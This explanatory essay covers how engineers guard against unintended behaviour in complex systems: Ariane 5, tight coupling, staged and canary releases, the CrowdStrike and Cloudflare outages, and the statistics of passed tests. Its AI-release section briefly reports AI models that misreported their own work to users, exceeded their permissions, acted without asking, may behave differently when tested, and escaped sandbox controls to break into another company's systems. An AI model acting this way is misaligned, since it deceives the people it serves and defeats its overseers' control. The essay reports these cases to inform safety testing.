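# Defences against unintended behaviour in complex automated systems: testing, monitoring, incident reporting and expertise

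## What unintended behaviour is and why complex systems produce it

Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its designers or operators did not want, whether or not any part of the system has failed. Examples include a valve that sticks open and an autopilot that follows its instructions exactly in a situation they were not written for. The makers of aircraft, reactors, large software services, medical equipment and AI models have four main defences against it. They test a system in stages before many people depend on it, monitor it in use, collect reports of what went wrong or nearly did, and consult people with long experience in the system's field. The effectiveness of each defence depends a good deal on the cause of the unwanted behaviour.

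The most familiar source of unintended behaviour is a part that breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards, gives the example of a tank that corrodes after moisture gets in, until the weakened wall ruptures at some operating pressure. Engineers have good remedies for this, such as using thicker metal, putting up a barrier or keeping a spare. Because such parts fail more or less at random, engineers can also estimate how often failures will happen.

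Behaviour can also be unwanted when every part works as specified but the specification is wrong for the situation. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped the car ferries in coastal Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry do exactly that, so the devices disabled the rental cars as specified, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

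Unintended behaviour can also arise when parts that each work correctly interact badly. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced false touchdown signals, as expected. The software responded to the signals by shutting down the descent engines, as required, while the lander was still 40 metres up. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, rather than a component failure accident. She argues that interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs become too complex for anyone to think through all the ways their parts can interact.

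There is no sharp line between a wrong specification and a bad interaction. The lander's software requirements could be described as incomplete, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces most software-related accidents to errors in requirements. The distinction is still useful because it affects what a reviewer needs to compare. A reviewer could have found the ferry problem by comparing the anti-theft device's specification with the conditions in which it would be used, but finding the lander's problem required comparing two specifications with each other.

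Bad interactions can arise even between copies of one machine. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some of them in the middle of the intersection. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the outage. Occasionally, however, a car requests confirmation before it goes. This had worked in smaller outages, but with nearly a third of the city dark, a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adjusted it to the size of its fleet. The company did not say how many cars stalled or for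 how long. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to resolve if the operators treat each car as independent of the rest.

### The loss of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996). The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine lit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs in detail the chain of events, in which no part had broken.

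A rocket steers using measurements of its attitude (which way it points) and its motion. On Ariane 5, a unit called the inertial reference system made these measurements and passed them to the main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, so that the main computer could switch over if the active unit failed. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

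Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, the engineers still let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight, because a late hold in the countdown would otherwise have required at least 45 minutes of realignment. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably, the Board wrote, because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

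The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the value stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The rest took less than three seconds. At 36.7 seconds after ignition, the conversion caused an error in the standby unit, which shut down, as the specification required after any error of this kind. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic bit pattern about its fault, which the main computer processed as flight data. These false data indicated a large deviation in attitude, and the nozzles swung to their extreme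 position to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system activated correctly.

The engineers had looked for exactly this danger. They had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause such an error, but protected only four because they were trying to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit used it. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the two real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the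 fault.

The spare unit gave no protection. Duplication works against random faults because two independent units rarely break at the same moment, but two copies with the same design error will go wrong in the same way when they receive the same input. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware faults, and complained that the result was the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The units could have kept supplying their best estimates.

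Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. By that measure, it is hard to fault Ariane 5's hardware, or even the shutdown, which the specification called for. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it depends on how the whole rocket behaves on its actual flight path. Replacing every component with a more reliable one of the same design would not have prevented the loss of the rocket.

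This flight illustrates two basic terms. A latent condition is a weakness that goes unnoticed in a system until other events expose it. The unprotected conversion was a latent condition that had caused no harm on Ariane 4. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Ariane 5 was in such a state once its main computer was steering by numbers that were not measurements. Whether anyone got hurt then depended on what was underneath, and the debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mostly mangrove swamp and savanna. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the hazard from the harm because designers have some control over the state of their system and very little over its surroundings.

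An incident is an event that harmed someone or something, or broke a safety limit. In this case, it was the loss of the rocket and its satellites. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so. Flight 501 was close to being a near miss, because the alignment routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later. On a somewhat gentler trajectory, the number might have come close to the limit without reaching it. The rocket would then have flown on with the weakness still in place, and an engineer might or might not have noticed it in the records afterwards.

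### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave an influential explanation of why careful people miss such combinations. His work on the question began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and his explanation rests on two properties of systems.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow illustrates it with an ordinary morning. A coffee pot cracks, and the delay makes someone rush out and lock the keys inside. The spare key is on loan to a friend. They could have borrowed a neighbour's car, but its generator has just died. The buses are on strike, so no taxis are free either. Each failure is trivial, and each had a backup. Few people would have foreseen that the taxis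 depended on the buses, or that a cracked coffee pot would leave someone needing a key they had lent out.

Tight coupling means that a system has no slack. Its processes run quickly, in a fixed order and without pauses, so a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A rail journey with three minutes to change trains is tightly coupled, because a passenger whose first train is four minutes late will miss the second. With an hour to change, the passenger would still catch it.

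Tight coupling and unexpected interactions can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to follow. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a mistaken decision can be delayed or reversed. Perrow, in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, places nuclear plants among the systems with both properties, in which he considers some accidents inevitable.

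One of the cases in his book shows how the two work together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi, grazed a sunken wreck that some charts had put in the wrong place. The gash was where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster. It reached the packing around a shaft and leaked through into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No drawing of the ship showed a route from that tank to the engine room. The crew, who could not have known what was burning, turned water hoses on the fire and spread the oil.

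Dulac and colleagues accept that Perrow identified the right two properties but think his account of accidents is too narrow. The accidents he describes begin with failures, usually small ones, whereas the Mars lander was lost without any. They also stress that designers can reduce both properties. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited interaction between them and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself cites it as a system that became safer in this way. The San Francisco taxis also had some slack, since Waymo could pause the service and direct the cars to pull over and park, but Ariane 5 could not stop in flight.

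### Behaviour learned from data

Engineers wrote the Ariane software line by line, so the Board could find the instruction that failed, look for the reasoning behind it and list the other variables at risk. Developers of a neural network, the kind of program inside current AI models, instead choose a structure, a large body of examples and a score that measures how close the outputs come to what they want. An automatic procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the score is good. Nobody has specified what the network should do with an input unlike any of the examples, but it will still produce some output.

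Leveson points out that failure exists only in relation to requirements, whether written or assumed; without any, every behaviour is acceptable. An engineer can state the correct output for every input to a routine that converts one number format to another, but no one can do this for a program that recognises pedestrians or answers medical questions. If developers could write out the complete rule, they would hardly need a machine to learn it from examples. A reviewer therefore has no complete specification to check the behaviour against, and has to judge it from samples.

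Conventional software and learned systems differ partly in degree. Ariane's specification was also incomplete in the one respect that mattered, though a reader who had the trajectory data could have found the gap. Engineers can still write partial requirements for a learned system. For example, a vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles however it computes its steering commands. Leveson and Thomas's method starts from such constraints because they apply whatever the cause. A constraint of this kind forbids an outcome but gives little help in finding the inputs that would cause it.

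### How unforeseen a failure was

After an accident, somebody usually says that nobody could have foreseen it, which can mean different things. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a "black swan" as an extreme event that is surprising relative to what someone knows or believes, and distinguishes three degrees of surprise.

Sometimes people considered the event but judged it too unlikely to matter. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. In other cases, the people responsible did not know of the danger, but others did. The rental company could have learned from anyone who had worked on a ferry that parked cars move. Other events had not occurred to anyone. The tanker's leak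 into its engine room is a plausible example, but this is nearly impossible to establish because some marine engineer may have worried about that shaft.

Engineers had considered the overflow behind the Ariane 5 failure and dismissed it, for reasons that held for the older rocket but not the new one. The people in the same programme who had calculated the new trajectory had the knowledge that would have changed the engineers' minds.

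Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object to Aven's broad use of the term "black swan". They would keep it for events unknown to everyone, and argue from cases that the wider meaning leads to poor risk management. They have a point, since an organisation that dismissed a known danger may be glad to call it a black swan. But their objection is to the label, and Aven's distinction between types of event is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. If people dismissed a danger as unlikely, someone should recheck the assumptions behind the estimate. If the danger was known elsewhere, the remedy is to find the people who know about it. If no one has imagined the event, a list of dangers will not help, and designers have to rely on measures that work whatever the cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide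 without predicting every way in which a ship might sink.

The four defences apply at different times and draw on different evidence. Staged testing takes place before full release, gradually increasing a system's exposure to the real world, and can reveal behaviour that the chosen conditions happen to provoke. Monitoring takes place while the system is in use and can detect whatever leaves a trace in the data people chose to collect. Incident reporting happens after something has gone wrong, or nearly has, and reveals what people noticed and were willing to describe. Domain expertise can be used at any time, even before the system is built, and covers dangers that someone in the field has met before or can imagine.

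## Testing in stages, from simulation to gradual release

In staged testing, developers decide at each step whether to continue. They aim to find unintended behaviour while little depends on the system. Industries divide the steps differently, but a full sequence is simulation, a bench test, shadow running, a limited trial, a canary release and full release.

### What each stage adds

Suppose a company has written a program that sets the doses of an insulin pump. In simulation, the program treats imaginary patients, modelled as equations for how blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin. The company can simulate millions of meals overnight, including situations too dangerous to try on a person. However, the simulation covers only what the modellers thought to include. If they left out fever, the company won't learn from these tests how the program doses a feverish patient.

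In a bench test, the real pump delivers its doses into a measuring glass. This can show that the motor lags behind its commands, or that the pump delivers too little when the battery is low. The Ariane 5 project missed this kind of check when it simulated the complete flight without the real guidance units.

In shadow running, the system decides but does not act. The program reads the sensors of real patients and records the doses it would have given, while nurses go on setting the actual doses. The program now has to handle sensors that slip off and patients who forget to report lunch. Cloudflare (2025), whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks, evaluates new firewall rules internally in much this way before offering them to customers. Shadow running cannot show the effects of the system's decisions, because they are never carried out.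 If the program would have given too much insulin at noon, the one o'clock reading will not reveal it, because the patient received the nurse's dose.

A limited trial lets the program act, perhaps on thirty volunteers in a hospital where staff are ready to take over. The developers can now see how patients respond to its doses, but only patients who agreed to take part and know that someone is watching.

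A canary release gives a change to a small share of ordinary users or machines first, so that faults can be found before they reach the rest. Full release can still reveal new problems, because some appear only when many users or machines are involved. The backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's taxis in San Francisco, for example, could form only once the fleet was large.

### What makes a stage useful

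A stage of testing can last weeks without teaching the developers anything. To be useful, it has to involve people or machines similar to those that will be exposed later, limit the harm they might suffer, and last long enough for faults to appear. The developers also need to decide in advance what result would make them stop, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result when a launch date is close. Finally, they need a way to undo the change, although restoring the old program on a drug pump does not reverse a dose already given.

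The software release procedure in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) meets most of these conditions. Before a release, each team must define which measurements indicate success or failure, how fast the release will spread and what to do if it fails. A new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from free customers, then from a growing percentage of all users. If the measurements indicate failure at any point, the system automatically restores the old version.

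Two of the conditions conflict here. Free customers are a sensible place to start because a failure harms them relatively little, but they presumably use fewer of the features that large companies pay for. A fault in one of those features could go unnoticed in the early steps.

### The arithmetic of a canary release

A canary release can only reveal a fault that occurs during the canary sessions. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000, at random. Each session has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it, so the chance that *n* sessions all avoid it is 0.9999 to the power *n*. For 10,000 sessions that is 0.37, so the fault has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 30,000 sessions. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one session in *N* requires about 3*N* sessions.

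The table applies this rule to an imaginary service that has a million sessions a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version.

| Fault strikes one session in | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time in the canary stage | Occurrences per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 days | 1 |

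Few companies would wait 300 days, so they will usually discover a one-in-a-million fault after full release. Sending 10 per cent of sessions to the new version would cut the wait to a month, but would expose ten times as many people to any other faults it has.

Running more test sessions does not help detect faults that take longer to appear than the test lasts. If a program slowly uses up memory and crashes after five days, a two-day canary stage will miss the problem whether it runs on ten machines or ten thousand. A dosing program that causes harm only over several years will pass any month-long trial.

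The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at random. But a program that fails in one session in 10,000 might be failing every time for one unusual kind of user, who accounts for that share of sessions. If the canary group contains no such users, the fault will never appear there.

Someone also has to notice the fault when it occurs. If one session in 1,000 fails for unrelated reasons, 10,000 canary sessions will produce about ten failures, give or take three, and one more caused by the fault will not stand out. It takes about 400,000 sessions for the extra failures, by then 40, to reach twice the usual random variation around the 400 expected. A new kind of crash is much easier to spot than a small rise in a common error.

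The small share limits the damage even when a fault is found slowly. If users take a week to notice and report the one-in-10,000 fault, about seven sessions will have gone wrong in the canary stage, compared with 700 after a full release.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, after the security company CrowdStrike sent them an update. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, uses a program called a sensor to monitor each computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

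CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program went through long tests, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sent out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new methods of attack. It regarded these files as configuration data and did not apply the staging that it used for code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule introduced in a new version of the sensor in February. The rule type had 21 fields, but the code behind it supplied only 20 values. In the tests, and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read a 21st value. One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read memory beyond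 the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. In an earlier, preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it had released the rules because of its March tests, its trust in the checking program, and the success of previous rules of this type. None of this was evidence about the 21st field. Ariane 4's successful flights had created similar false confidence.

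A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault. Affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of notification, so a canary group of a hundred machines would have been more than enough.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing stages. A new rule goes to a canary group and then to successively wider rings of machines, and the company waits and collects data at each ring before moving to the next. Customers can choose when and where to accept the rules. The company also corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values.

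### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare released its software in careful stages but sent settings and data files to its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, one of these files caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. The model reads a file that lists the traits it should consider. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network to keep up with attackers who change their tactics. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The list grew past the 200-trait limit of the software that carries customers' traffic, and the software failed.

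The engineers had been making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as bad and good files went out. The engineers at first mistook this for an attack. Changing the database gradually did not protect customers, because the resulting files were not released in stages.

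Cloudflare was still working on remedies when it had another outage, on 5 December. Its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The protection required a larger memory buffer, which they were rolling out in steps. During the rollout they noticed that their internal tool for testing firewall rules, which works like shadow running, could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off. The settings system sent that instruction to every server within seconds. Nobody had used this off switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered an error that had been in the older version of the traffic software for years. Cloudflare reported that websites accounting for 28 per cent of its traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

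Both faults were obvious as soon as they occurred, and releasing a change to a small group first is best at catching such faults. In December, though, only sites using the older software with a particular set of rules failed, so the first group would have needed to include some of them.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work it says would have prevented the two outages. It now mostly releases settings and data files in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback, as it does with software. A machine that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one.

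The work itself caused an outage, which Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. Engineers wrote an automatic task to replace this risky manual job, but a bug made it fetch the list of all such blocks instead of those awaiting removal, and it began deleting them. The company had tested the steps a customer would take but not a task that ran by itself, and its test data did not resemble the real data closely enough. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the failure.

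The task worked through the list gradually, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The slow pace limited the damage, but this was not a staged release, because nobody had set a point at which to check the results and decide whether to continue. The outage lasted just over six hours, and the engineers spent most of that time restoring what the task had removed.

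In July 2024 and in November 2025, companies that were careful with code were much less careful with the data it reads. A program's behaviour depends on both, so old code can behave in untested ways when it reads a new file. A company that puts only its code through staged testing and release therefore leaves out much of what can change its system's behaviour, often the part that changes most frequently.

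### Staged release of AI models

By late 2026 AI developers were using a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides it into research in sandboxes (isolated computer environments), internal deployment, where the company tests and closely monitors the model's behaviour, and external deployment. Shadow running is difficult for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software. Each of an agent's actions depends on the result of the last, so developers learn little from an agent that cannot act.

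Anthropic used a limited trial in an unusual way in April 2026. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in its ability to find them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

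The restricted stage served as much to give defenders a head start as to test the model. As a test, it could show how the model performed when professionals used it on real software, but it could reveal little about how strangers would try to misuse the model, because the restriction was meant to keep them out.

Later in June, Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 after a directive from the US Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A developer can withdraw a model this way while it runs on computers the developer controls, but cannot undo the release of a model it has published for anyone to download.

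OpenAI stopped twice at earlier stages. In August it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules then required it to add stronger safeguards before release.

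The resulting model, GPT-6 Astra, was given a new test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when faced with a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that it never did, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also push ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools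 even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but its behaviour had not improved along with its ability. A good test result for one version of a model is evidence about that version, and the next version has to be tested afresh.

The internal tests revealed these faults before any customer encountered them. The tests could not show how often the faults would have caused trouble in ordinary use, or what other problems customers' varied tasks might have exposed. Unlike an insulin pump, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and gives this awareness as one reason.

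A canary release would partly solve this problem, because its users are real. It limits harm by limiting the number of users, but even a small share of users with a very capable hacking model could do a great deal of damage. AI developers therefore have to rely more than Cloudflare does on the early stages, where the evidence is less realistic. Even those stages carry some risk. In one internal test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a checkpoint well before release, where a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on its most advanced models.

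### The cost of waiting

Releasing a change in stages delays its benefits, and the delay matters most for security fixes. Attackers can study a released fix to find the flaw it closes, so machines still waiting for it may be in more danger than before the release. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare therefore had good reasons to build their fast channels.

However, even a short stage can catch the worst faults. On 5 December, Cloudflare's bad setting had reached the whole network by 08:48, and automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Ten minutes on a few well-chosen servers would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. The change that skipped gradual release was not urgent either. It only turned off an internal tool, and the protection against the React flaw was already going out in steps.

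A rough calculation shows when a ten-minute canary stage is worth the delay. Suppose that one update in 1,000 would put every machine out of action for a day, and that the canary stage would catch it. The stage then prevents an average of 1.4 minutes of downtime per machine for each update. Suppose also that each machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack during those ten minutes that the update would have stopped. Waiting is worthwhile unless such an attack does more harm than 100 days of downtime. If an attack is spreading fast and the chance is 1 in 100, waiting is a mistake if the attack does more harm than about two and a half hours of downtime. Companies should therefore skip the stage in some emergencies, but these should be uncommon. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

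With AI models the delay can last weeks or months, and the balance is harder to judge. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, but objected to making this the normal practice. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it complained that such restrictions keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage over attackers.

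Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview partly answers this objection, since some defenders received the model first. But giving it only to selected organisations leaves other defenders waiting with flaws still in their software.

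## What a passed test does and does not show

A system that has passed every test may still have a fault that the tests did not trigger. If the tests resemble the system's later use, the number passed gives an upper bound on how often such a fault is likely to occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. As in the canary calculation, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. After a clean run, statisticians ask how large *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have made the clean run less than 5 per cent likely, so the limit is the value at which

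(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If an insulin pump delivers 3,000 doses correctly, its makers can state with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 doses.

The result is an upper limit on the pump's failure rate, and the true rate may be much lower. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the pump was bad.

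For civil airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

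By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft about 340 years.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this arithmetic and concluded that there was none. They used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies of a system with that failure rate without a break would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

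Programmers can fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to estimate how many corrections a program needs to meet the target, but making those corrections can still require impractically long testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

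Faults that often cause errors tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it brings less benefit. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that correcting a fault can introduce a new one, which may be worse.

Another shortcut is to have three teams write separate programs from the same specification and let the majority decide. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. Testers could check that rate in about five weeks at one run per second. If the errors are independent, two programs will be wrong on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

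The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which was not true when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation, which applies even when the teams never share a mistake, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

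It is also very hard to verify by testing that programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

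Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a test. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of another million. An observer who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours must have been nearly as confident of that before the test.

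The grounds for the earlier belief therefore matter. Littlewood and Strigini accept several kinds of evidence besides testing, including experience with similar products, a simple design, small changes to a proven design, and mathematical proof. They doubt that any of these can justify a figure like one in a billion. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Even this assumes that the first ten met their targets, which would itself be hard to establish. Combining evidence helps, but they think it still falls well short.

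They suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time barred engineers from assuming that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support a claim at that limit, which is a feasible test for many systems.

Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but note that engineers must then be able to trust the test equipment. A billion simulated hours are of little use if the simulator is wrong, or if the program that checks the results accepts wrong ones. They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that one fixed limit applies to all software. Engineers can support a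 stronger claim about a protection system of a few lines than about an air traffic control network. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to the standard itself, ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Robotaxis and road deaths

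Fatal road crashes are much more common than the aviation target allows, so the amount of testing required for cars is at least imaginable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving constantly at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

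Google's project became Waymo, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency for its own crashes and police records for the human ones. It gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human figure for injury crashes because people do not report all of them to the police.

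On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about three crashes of the second kind, where human drivers would have had about 58.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports the general direction of these results. It counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's cars a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers across four cities. The study covered July 2021 to December 2024 and used 736 crash reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that, outside Austin, the reduction ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76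 per cent in Phoenix. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, and Waymo's own data show fewer injuries. The comparisons do not settle whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of no deaths over that distance and about a 20 per cent chance of no more than one, so one or two fatal crashes could change the conclusion.

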